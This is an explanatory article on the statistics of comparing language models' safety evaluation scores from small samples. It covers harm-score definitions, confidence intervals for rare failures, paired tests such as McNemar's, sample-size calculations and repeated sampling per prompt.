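# Ranking language models by safety from small samples, and which significance tests suit heavy-tailed scores

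## What a safety score measures and what "more robust" can mean

A safety evaluation tests how a language model responds to requests that could lead to harm. The evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, scores each response and condenses the scores into a few numbers. AI developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and academic groups and government institutes publish their own. People often use the numbers to rank one model, or one company's family of models, as "more robust" than another. Many evaluations use only a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, so a single very bad response can move an average by more than the gap between two models. Statistical methods can help judge whether so little data supports a ranking, but only once it is clear what the score measures and which sense of "more robust" is meant.

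### From a prompt to a score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a fairly typical evaluation. Testers send the model single requests that are harmful or clearly break the company's usage policy, spread over 16 policy areas and seven languages. A judge (in general a person, a rule or another model) decides whether each response helped with the harm. The published score, 94.67%, is the share of responses that did not. In one case the model declined to give a requested injection dose, then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and flagged many responses of this kind for their procedural detail, even where they discouraged drug use. A judge with a narrower definition of harm would have counted them as safe.

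Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the same chain in symbols in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The response is $R = L(P; \phi)$, where $L$ is the system, $P$ the prompt and $\phi$ the settings, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words). The judge is a function $J(R; P)$ that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. When the prompts are adversarial, the average of these scores is the attack success rate, the share of attempts whose response the judge counts as harmful.

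Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the settings. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored lower on Anthropic's test than the older Claude Opus 5 (94.67% against 96.34%). With the system prompt of the consumer product claude.ai, it scored higher (99.53% against 98.54%). A claim about a model's safety therefore applies to the configuration tested, not to the model in general.

*ADVERSA* (2026) uses a five-point rubric instead of a pass/fail score, because a pass/fail score cannot separate a complete refusal from a response that offers general information but no usable detail. Three judge models score each response. The response counts as a jailbreak, a successful attempt to get round the model's safeguards, if the median score is at least 4, which means at least two judges gave it 4 or more. This cut-off discards much of the detail the rubric adds. A model that scores 1 on every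 prompt and a model that scores 3 on every prompt both have an attack success rate of zero.

Graded scores can also be ambiguous. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, has a judge model give each run a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a half-finished task. As *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains, this score tracks how well the agent carried out the task, and a separate judge records whether the agent refused. An agent that agrees to help but does the task badly can therefore get a low score, which suggests that it did less damage but not that it was unwilling to help.

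Some evaluators also transform the graded score. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave eleven models 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three judge models assess every response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. They combined the assessments into one value $h$ between 0 and 1, then replaced it with $-\log(1-h)$, adding a tiny constant to keep the logarithm finite. An $h$ of 0.9 becomes 2.3 and an $h$ of 0.99 becomes 4.6, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much to the score as going from 0 to 0.9. The transformation never changes which of two responses is worse, but it can change which of two models has the worse average.

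Whatever its units, the number that a judge gives to one response is the harm score, and higher is worse.

### From the sample to the population

An evaluator who runs 20 prompts has a sample. They usually want to learn about a prompt population, the set or distribution of prompts to which their claim applies, such as all requests for help with fraud. The estimand is the quantity in that population that they want to estimate.

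Chouldechova and colleagues separate three kinds of claim that are often confused. Suppose one attack method succeeds on 65% of the prompts in a test and another on 40%. Saying that the first rate is higher is a descriptive claim about those prompts, which nobody can dispute. Saying that the first method would also succeed more often across the population is an inferential claim, which needs statistics. Calling the first method "superior" is an evaluative claim, which needs the further premise that the estimand captures superiority. They go on to argue that it also needs the two estimands to be comparable.

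An evaluator can also choose to care only about the fixed set of prompts. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls performance on the questions in the benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for the luck of which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about robustness nearly always concern the wider universe of questions.

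The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of that average over repeated samples of the same size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the usual estimate for $n$ independent prompts, $SE = s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the sample. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for sampling error. The textbook 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Coverage is the share of repeated studies whose intervals would contain the true value. With few prompts, the textbook interval's coverage can fall below 95%.

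A null hypothesis is the statement that a test may reject, typically that two models have the same expected harm score. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size, and a test with low power will often miss a difference that matters.

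In a paired comparison, both models answer the same prompts, which gives one difference per prompt, $d_i = x_{A,i} - x_{B,i}$. The standard error of the average difference is $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If each model answers its own independent set of prompts, it is $\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}$. Pairing usually reduces the standard error, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and the subtraction removes this shared difficulty.

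### Four claims behind one phrase

Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the harm scores of models A and B on the same randomly chosen prompt from the population. "A is more robust than B" can mean at least four things.

The most common reading is that A has the lower expected harm score, $E[X_A] < E[X_B]$. This suits anyone who cares about total harm over many uses, provided that the score's units are meaningful, because an average treats ten responses at 9 the same as one at 90 and nine at 0. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define an agent's safety score as $1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$, with severity at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations on 10% of tasks gets 0.975, the same score as one that commits high-severity violations on 2.5% of tasks. They exclude this score from their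 overall reliability average because, they argue, averaging hides rare catastrophes. The objection is sound, but it also applies to the safety score, which is itself one minus an average.

A different claim is that A scores lower than B on most prompts, $P(X_A < X_B) > 1/2$. This depends only on which score is lower on each prompt, so it remains true under any transformation that preserves order, including SHARP's logarithm. It is useful for rubric scores, where the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, but it ignores the size of the differences.

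"Robust" can also mean steady, so that A is more robust than B if $\mathrm{Var}(X_A) < \mathrm{Var}(X_B)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(X) = E[(X - E[X])^2]$. Scores may vary across prompts, repeated runs of one prompt or rewordings of one request, and anyone claiming steadiness should say which they mean. Rabanser and colleagues reserve "robustness" for stability under changed conditions. For rewordings, they measure it as accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. They measure consistency across runs separately, as the average over tasks of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate on a task. Steadiness alone is a poor guide to safety, because a model with a harm score of 90 on every prompt has zero variance, and their consistency measure is 1 for an agent that always fails as well as for one that always succeeds.

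The last reading is about the worst cases. Fewer extreme failures means a lower exceedance probability, $P(X_A > t) < P(X_B > t)$, for some threshold $t$ that marks a serious failure. Milder extreme failures means a lower conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm score over the worst-scoring share of prompts. For the worst 5%, the claim is $\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%}(A) < \mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%}(B)$. The main argument for caring about these quantities is scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) starts from the point that people query models billions of times a day. At a billion daily queries, a failure with a probability of one in a million happens about a thousand times a day.

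These readings rarely disagree in SHARP's results. Of the 55 pairs of models, only one changes order between mean log-risk and CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro has a slightly higher mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower CVaR (3.499 against 3.782). Abhishek and colleagues write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but in their table of overall log-risk, models whose means lie within a tenth of each other differ by at most about 13% in CVaR. A small artificial example shows that models with similar means can differ much more than that in the tail.

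### An invented data set of twenty prompts

In an invented example, two models answer the same 20 prompts, and a judge gives each response a harm score from 0 to 100. Model A scores 2 on nineteen prompts and 90 on the other. Model B scores 6 on all twenty. A's mean is $(19 \times 2 + 90)/20 = 6.4$ and B's is 6.0.

| Claim | Sample statistic | Model A | Model B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower expected harm score | Mean | 6.4 | 6.0 | B |
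| Lower score on most prompts | Prompts with the lower score | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | A |
| Less variation | Standard deviation across prompts | 19.7 | 0 | B |
| Fewer extreme failures | Share of scores above 50 | 5% | 0% | B |
| Milder extreme failures | CVaR, worst 5% (one prompt) | 90 | 6 | B |

A is better on 95% of the prompts but worse on every other line of the table. Neither model is more robust in any absolute sense. Someone choosing a homework helper might well prefer A if a score of 90 means a rude joke, but should probably prefer B if it means working instructions for a weapon.

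Some of these orderings are also fragile. If the judge had given A's one bad response 81 instead of 90, A's mean would be 5.95 and the first line would favour A. If the threshold for a failure were 5 instead of 50, A would fail on 5% of prompts and B on all of them. Transforming the scores can also change which model has the lower mean. Dividing the scores by 100 and applying SHARP's logarithm gives A a mean of 0.134, more than double B's 0.062. Taking square roots of the original scores reverses the order, with means of 1.82 for A and 2.45 for B. The count of 19 in 20, the standard deviation and the CVaR each still favour the same model under all of these changes.

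All of this describes only the twenty prompts. Drawing conclusions about a population requires significance tests, which can give different results on the same numbers because they test different claims.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

Two averages can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. Before running any test, many readers look at a chart of averages and wrongly conclude that a difference is not significant because the error bars overlap.

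When two averages come from independent samples and have the same standard error $SE$, their 95% intervals just touch if the averages are $2 \times 1.96 = 3.92$ standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is only $\sqrt{SE^2 + SE^2} = 1.41\,SE$, because the two errors are independent and partly cancel. The difference is therefore $3.92/1.41 = 2.77$ of its own standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, gives this figure and calculates that p reaches 0.05 only when the intervals overlap by a little over half the length of one arm, the distance from the average to the end of its bar. This rule of thumb holds for independent samples of at least 10 whose intervals differ in width by no more than a factor of two.

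Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* gave the same result. The 95% intervals from populations with the same mean overlapped in 99.46% of 10,000 trials, so calling a difference significant only when the intervals don't overlap amounts to testing at about the 0.5% level. Using 84% intervals came closest to matching a test at the 5% level.

Anthropic's child-safety results can be checked by calculating an interval for the difference between two scores. In multi-turn conversations, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84% of the time (± 6%) and Opus 5 86% (± 4%), and Anthropic calls results of this kind "within the margin of error". If the ± figures are the half-widths of 95% intervals and the samples are independent, the difference is 2 points, plus or minus $\sqrt{6^2 + 4^2} = 7.2$. That range includes zero, which is consistent with Anthropic's description. If Opus 5 had scored 93% with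 the same ± 4%, the two models' intervals would still overlap between 89% and 90%, but the difference would be 9 points plus or minus 7.2, which excludes zero.

When both models answer the same prompts, overlap between their intervals is even less informative. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A SE_B}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. With equal standard errors and $r = 0.8$, a difference of 1.24 times either model's standard error is enough for p = 0.05, even though each average lies well inside the other's interval. Overlap therefore doesn't show that there is no difference. A gap between the intervals is still good evidence of a difference, because the standard error of the difference can never exceed $SE_A + SE_B$.

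Abhishek and colleagues come close to this error when they sort models into risk tiers by whether their CVaR intervals overlap, and treat differences between overlapping models as unresolved. All eleven models answered the same 901 prompts, but the intervals don't account for this pairing. The paper's paired bootstrap is a better tool because it redraws the prompts many times with replacement and recomputes the difference in CVaR each time. It separated 80% of the model pairs at the 95% level.

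## Pass/fail scores from few prompts

In a pass/fail evaluation, every harm score is 1 or 0, so the average score is the failure rate $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of failures and $n$ is the number of prompts. The only unknown is the true failure rate $p$, so the statistics are simpler than for graded scores. Problems arise when failures are rare, as in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, where the rates ran from about 0.5% to 5%.

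### The usual interval and where it breaks

A score $X$ that can only be 0 or 1 satisfies $X^2 = X$, so its variance is $E[X^2] - E[X]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent scores has variance $p(1-p)/n$. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores follows an approximately normal distribution, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Since nobody knows $p$, the textbook formula puts the observed rate $\hat p = k/n$ in its place:

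$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. It goes wrong because it substitutes $\hat p$ for $p$. With no failures in 50 responses, $\hat p$ and the square root are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 50 safe responses don't prove that the model never fails. With 2 failures in 50, it runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible negative failure rates.

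If a model's true failure rate is 2% and the evaluator runs 50 prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. The interval misses the true rate every time that happens, so its coverage is 64% instead of the nominal 95%. Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that the formula's average coverage with 20 observations is 85.1%, and that coverage falls close to zero for extreme rates.

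### Three intervals that hold up better

The Wilson interval keeps the unknown $p$ in the standard error. It contains every value of $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate, so that $|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ with $z = 1.96$. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

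With no failures the interval runs from 0 to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which for 50 prompts is 7.1%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation and uses the binomial distribution, the exact distribution of the number of failures in $n$ independent tries. Its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more would:

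$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^j(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^j(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025$$

When $k = 0$, the lower end is 0. Coverage is at least 95% for every true rate and sample size, but this guarantee usually makes the interval wider than it needs to be.

The third interval is Bayesian. The evaluator starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution (the posterior) is $\text{Beta}(1+k,\ 1+n-k)$, and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside this interval. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals don't support that interpretation, although people often read them that way.

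| Method | 0 failures in 50 | 2 failures in 50 | Coverage with 50 prompts if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −1.4% to 9.4% | 64% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.5% to 13.7% | 98% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 1.2% to 13.5% | 92% |

No method produces intervals that contain the true failure rate exactly 95% of the time, because the number of failures is a whole number and coverage jumps as the true rate changes. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that reviewers of these methods often recommend the Wilson interval for general use.

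When a model has no failures, a natural figure to report is the one-sided upper bound, the highest failure rate that the data don't rule out at 95% confidence. At that rate, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts is 5%, so $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For 50 prompts this gives 5.8%, so a model with a perfect score could still be failing on about one request in seventeen.

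The bound is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 6% for 50 prompts, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. The bound is valid only if the prompts are independent, so it doesn't apply to fifty paraphrases of one request.

### The simulations of Bowyer and colleagues

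Bowyer and colleagues tested how these intervals perform at realistic evaluation sizes. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and they repeated this with five random seeds. They built intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the true rate.

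At 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, averaged over all success rates from 0 to 1. The average is close to 95% because most of those rates are far from the extremes where the formula fails. If the true failure rate is 2%, coverage with 100 prompts is about 87% by direct calculation.

The bootstrap did badly too, even with 10,000 resamples per data set. When all 50 results are passes, for example, every resample is also 50 passes, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at all four sizes, but the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

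A second experiment grouped the questions into clusters, as when several questions concern one passage of text. Each cluster had its own success rate, which varied around the language model's overall rate. On small data sets, intervals based on the standard error had inadequate coverage, even with a correction for clustering. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave adequate coverage. But the Bayesian model had the same structure as the process that generated the data, and real evaluators don't know what process generated theirs.

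In the main experiments, the true rates came from the same distribution that the Bayesian intervals assumed as their prior. Bowyer and colleagues also drew true rates that clustered around 83%, 50% or 17% while keeping the uniform prior. For a single model, the Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small data sets but improved as the data grew, which is a fairly benign failure. The most extreme rate in their fixed-rate checks was a 95% success rate, so those checks didn't cover the 1% or 2% failure rates that matter for many safety evaluations.

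For a single model, they recommend a Wilson interval or an interval from the Beta posterior. For comparisons, they recommend Bayesian intervals, in a paired version if both models answered the same questions. They accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions but don't give a minimum size, because the safe size depends on the context.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply. It reports similar simulations at twelve fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, and they made a stronger case against the normal approximation. Its 95% intervals covered the true rate 69% of the time with 15 prompts and 91% with 100, and the ordinary bootstrap was nearly identical. Support for the Beta posterior was a bit weaker. Its coverage averaged 95% but fell to 81% in the worst setting, whereas the Wilson interval,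 which Arawjo recommends, never fell below 91%. Ten prompts and a true failure rate of 2% would produce a figure close to 81%, because the chance of at least one failure is 18%, and even a single failure gives a Beta interval that starts at 2.3%, just above the true rate.

The normal approximation did much better on samples from real benchmarks, with 95% coverage at 100 prompts. How far its coverage falls short therefore depends on how close the rates are to 0 or 1. The Wilson interval is the safer default for rare failures and takes no extra computation.

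### Two models on separate prompts

Suppose model A fails on 2 of 50 prompts and model B fails on 6 of a different 50. Their failure rates are 4% and 12%, so someone could report that B is three times as likely to fail.

Fisher's exact test takes the total of eight failures as given. If the two models have the same failure rate, each set of eight responses among the hundred is equally likely to be the set that failed. The probability that exactly $k$ of the eight belong to A is

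$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{50}{k}\binom{50}{8-k}}{\binom{100}{8}}$$

Adding this up for $k$ = 0, 1 and 2 gives 0.134. A split at least as uneven in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.27. For p to fall below 0.05, B would have to fail on 10 of its prompts, since nine failures give 0.051.

Fisher's test is conservative. Bowyer and colleagues used it to build intervals for the odds ratio, which is one model's odds $p/(1-p)$ divided by the other's. The intervals always contained the true value at least as often as they should, but they were too wide, and 17% of them were infinitely wide when there were only 10 questions.

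Their Bayesian alternative gives the probability that one model has a lower failure rate than the other. With uniform priors, that probability is 92% for A, which had 2 failures to B's 6. They explain the gap between the two methods with a 1969 result showing that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with priors stacked as heavily as possible against the conclusion, which here means assuming that A always fails and B never does. Under those priors the probability that A is better drops to 87%, and the remaining 13% is exactly half of Fisher's p-value. The same eight failures can therefore look like decent evidence or very little, depending on the priors, but neither probability would justify publishing a ranking.

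*Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach from pass/fail scores to graded rubrics. It advises evaluators to declare a difference only when the two models' intervals don't overlap. That rule is too strict, for the reason already given about error bars.

### Two models on the same prompts

If both models answer the same 50 prompts, the prompts on which both pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the discordant prompts, those on which exactly one model fails. Let $b$ be the number that only A fails and $c$ the number that only B fails. If the models have equal failure rates, each discordant prompt is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With $m = b + c$, the exact two-sided p-value is

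$$p = 2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{m}{j}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

capped at 1. The smallest value comes when all the discordant prompts go the same way, and it is $2 \times (1/2)^m$. Five such prompts give 0.0625 and six give 0.031. No paired comparison with fewer than six discordant prompts can reach p < 0.05 with this test, however many prompts the two models answered.

In the example, B has four more failures than A, and the p-value depends on how many failures they share. If both of A's failures are among B's six, then $b = 0$, $c = 4$ and p is 0.125. If they share one failure, p is 0.22, and if they share none, it is 0.29. So with 50 prompts, failure rates of 4% and 12% cannot differ significantly by this test, whatever the overlap.

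Two other versions of the test are less strict. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result and needs five prompts in one direction to reach p < 0.05. The large-sample version compares $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with a chi-squared distribution. With four prompts in one direction, it gives p = 0.046, while the exact test gives 0.125. The choice can matter even on a big benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models that differ by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions, where the large-sample version gives p = 0.049 and the exact one 0.054. An evaluator should pick the version before seeing the data. Arawjo recommends mid-p for small samples, which is reasonable because the exact test usually produces fewer false positives than the 5% it allows.

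A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be. For an interval, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary prompt to each discordant count. With $\tilde p_b = (b+1)/(n+2)$ and $\tilde p_c = (c+1)/(n+2)$, the interval for the difference in failure rates is

$$\tilde p_c - \tilde p_b \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_b + \tilde p_c - (\tilde p_c - \tilde p_b)^2}{n+2}}$$

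For $b = 0$ and $c = 4$, the interval runs from −1.3 to 16.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with B being slightly safer or far more dangerous. In Arawjo's simulations, the worst coverage of this interval was 92%, against 89% for the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. The advantage is modest, but the interval can also be calculated in a spreadsheet. The paired bootstrap's coverage was only 63% with 15 prompts and 89% with 100.

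### How many prompts a comparison needs

An evaluator can work out the required sample size before running anything. For p below 0.05, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in all. For models tested on separate prompts, the squared standard error is $[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)]/n$. Setting the true difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives the number of prompts per model:

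$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

A comparison needs about 177 prompts per model to tell a 4% failure rate from a 12% one, and about 2,300 to tell 1% from 2%. One model is at least twice as likely to fail as the other in both pairs, but the second pair needs more prompts because its gap is 1 percentage point instead of 8, and the formula divides by the square of the gap. The power to tell 4% from 12% is only about 32% with 50 prompts per model. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the normal approximation. Fisher's test would need roughly 200 prompts per model instead of 177.

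For models that answer the same prompts, Kotawala gives the same formula with a different variance:

$$\sigma_D^2 = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' failures. For pass/fail scores, this variance equals the share of discordant prompts minus the squared difference in failure rates. If the models' failures are uncorrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, fewer prompts are discordant and the paired comparison needs fewer prompts. If they tend to fail on different prompts, which could happen when two developers train against different attacks, $\rho$ is negative and the paired comparison needs more prompts than the separate comparison.

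Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number of prompts by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Those were accuracy benchmarks, and the reduction may be smaller for safety tests where failures are rare. Two models with different failure rates cannot fail on exactly the same prompts, so the maximum value of $\rho$ is below 1. For failure rates of 4% and 12%, the maximum is 0.55, which occurs when B fails every prompt that A fails. The formula then gives about 90 prompts. That is too few for McNemar's exact test, because 90 prompts would yield about seven discordant ones on average and often fewer than the necessary six. A direct calculation gives 98. For 1% against 2%, the best case is about 780 prompts, down from 2,300.

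All these numbers are based on a binomial model of failures. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than this model predicts, especially for AI agents, so the required sample size may well be larger.

### A comparison of guardrail models

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) uses McNemar's test to compare ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach the main language model. Young gave each one the same 1,445 prompts, some harmful and some benign, and counted how often it made the right decision. (Young does not explain why the paper's table of prompt sources adds up to 1,545.) Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B came first with 85.3%, ahead of the Allen Institute's WildGuard-7B with 82.8%. Young reports p < 0.001 for every comparison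 with the top model, which is below the threshold of 0.0011 that corrects for comparing all 45 possible pairs.

This kind of test suits the design, and the sample is large enough that the choice of interval hardly matters. Young's bootstrap interval for Qwen3Guard, 83.4% to 87.1%, is almost the same as the Wilson interval. Young justifies the bootstrap by saying it stays reliable for accuracies near 0 or 1, but that is wrong for small samples.

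The paper doesn't report the discordant counts, $b$ and $c$, which determine the test's p-value. A gap of 2.5 points on 1,445 prompts is about 36 prompts. The large-sample test gives p < 0.001 for that gap only if the two models disagreed on at most about 120 prompts, since $36^2/120$ is about 10.8. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on nearly 390, and the same gap would have given a p-value of about 0.07. Two good classifiers may well make mostly the same mistakes, so the published result is plausible, but readers would need $b$ and $c$ for each pair to check it.

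The result is also specific to its mix of prompts, about 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard beat WildGuard on the public prompts, 91.0% to 87.1%, but lost to it on the new ones, 33.8% to 41.5%. The best score on the new prompts was 51.0%, from Meta's small LlamaGuard-3-1B, which ranked sixth overall. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks or seen some of their prompts in training.

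There are only 145 new prompts, so the small-sample problems return. WildGuard's lead there is about 11 prompts, which would be significant under the exact test only if the two models disagreed on no more than 25 of the 145. LlamaGuard-3-1B leads Qwen3Guard by about 25 prompts, which gives p below 0.05 however the errors overlap, though not necessarily below the stricter threshold for 45 pairs. The evidence that Qwen3Guard loses first place on new prompts is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for which model should replace it is much weaker, because LlamaGuard-3-1B leads the next model, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, by only about two prompts.

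## How many independent observations an evaluation contains

The sample sizes calculated for pass/fail scores assume that every prompt is drawn independently from the prompt population. Evaluators often break this assumption by collecting several answers to each prompt, rewording one request many times or setting several tasks in the same simulated environment. Results that share a source tend to be similar, so each adds less information than a result from a new, independent prompt would. An evaluation with thousands of responses can therefore support no stronger conclusions than one with a few dozen independent prompts.

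### More answers or more prompts

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Suppose an evaluator collects $k$ answers to each of $n$ independent prompts ($k$ no longer stands for a number of failures). Each prompt has its own expected harm score, the average over endlessly many answers. Let $\sigma_P^2$ be the variance of these expected scores across the prompt population, and let $\sigma_G^2$ be the variance among answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts. Averaging $k$ answers divides the second variance by $k$, and averaging over $n$ prompts divides both by $n$:

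$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{nk}$$

More answers per prompt shrink only the second term. With unlimited answers, the variance would still be $\sigma_P^2/n$, because the evaluator would know exactly how the model behaves on these $n$ prompts but would remain uncertain about others. The first term drops out only if the claim is about performance on the test prompts alone, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

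The relative size of the two variances determines how much extra answers help. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature sets how random the word choice is). A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had answers with different labels. For some prompts, the labels differed even at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most likely next word. Larsen suspects that tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic caused this.

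With temperatures pooled, a single answer matched the majority label among the 20 answers 92.4% of the time. At a fixed temperature, with five answers as the reference, agreement ranged from 97.7% at temperature 0 to 94.2% at temperature 1. Some of the disagreement may also come from the judge. When Larsen kept only the answers on which two judge models agreed, the share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

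Some answers make a prompt look worse than it is and others make it look better. These errors tend to cancel in an average, so we can't conclude that a one-answer evaluation gets the failure rate wrong by 7.6 percentage points. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, and voting among answers for high-stakes decisions. Voting is risky if the aim is to estimate a failure rate. A model that gives a harmful answer 30% of the time on every prompt has a failure rate of 30%, but a majority vote over 20 answers would record almost none of those failures. Averaging the answers avoids this problem.

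Larsen's results also give a rough estimate of the two variances. If partial help counts as a failure, the majority label covers 96.8% of the answers to a prompt on average. A prompt whose majority label covers a share $q$ of its answers has a variance of $q(1-q)$, which is between $(1-q)/2$ and $1-q$. That puts $\sigma_G^2$ between 0.016 and 0.032. The total variance implied by the four models' refusal rates averages about 0.139, so randomness in the answers accounts for roughly 12% to 23% of it and differences between prompts account for the rest.

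The table below assumes that a model fails on 10% of answers and that a fifth of the variance comes from randomness in the answers. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between two such models in a paired comparison, assuming their expected scores have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts.

| Design | Responses per model | Standard error, one model (points) | Standard error, paired difference (points) |
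|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, 1 answer each | 50 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 50 prompts, 10 answers each | 500 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 50 prompts, 1,000 answers each | 50,000 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 500 prompts, 1 answer each | 500 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Collecting ten answers per prompt barely helps when evaluating a single model. It helps much more in the paired comparison, because pairing removes the effect of prompt difficulty that both models share but leaves the random variation in each model's answers. In both columns, it is still better to use the 500 responses on new prompts.

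Collecting several answers per prompt makes sense when good prompts are expensive to write. If a new prompt costs $c_P$ and an extra answer costs $c_A$, including the cost of judging it, the most precise design for a fixed budget has $k = \sqrt{(c_P/c_A)(\sigma_G^2/\sigma_P^2)}$ answers per prompt. With the table's single-model variances, this gives five answers per prompt when a prompt costs 100 times as much as an answer, and one when it costs four times as much.

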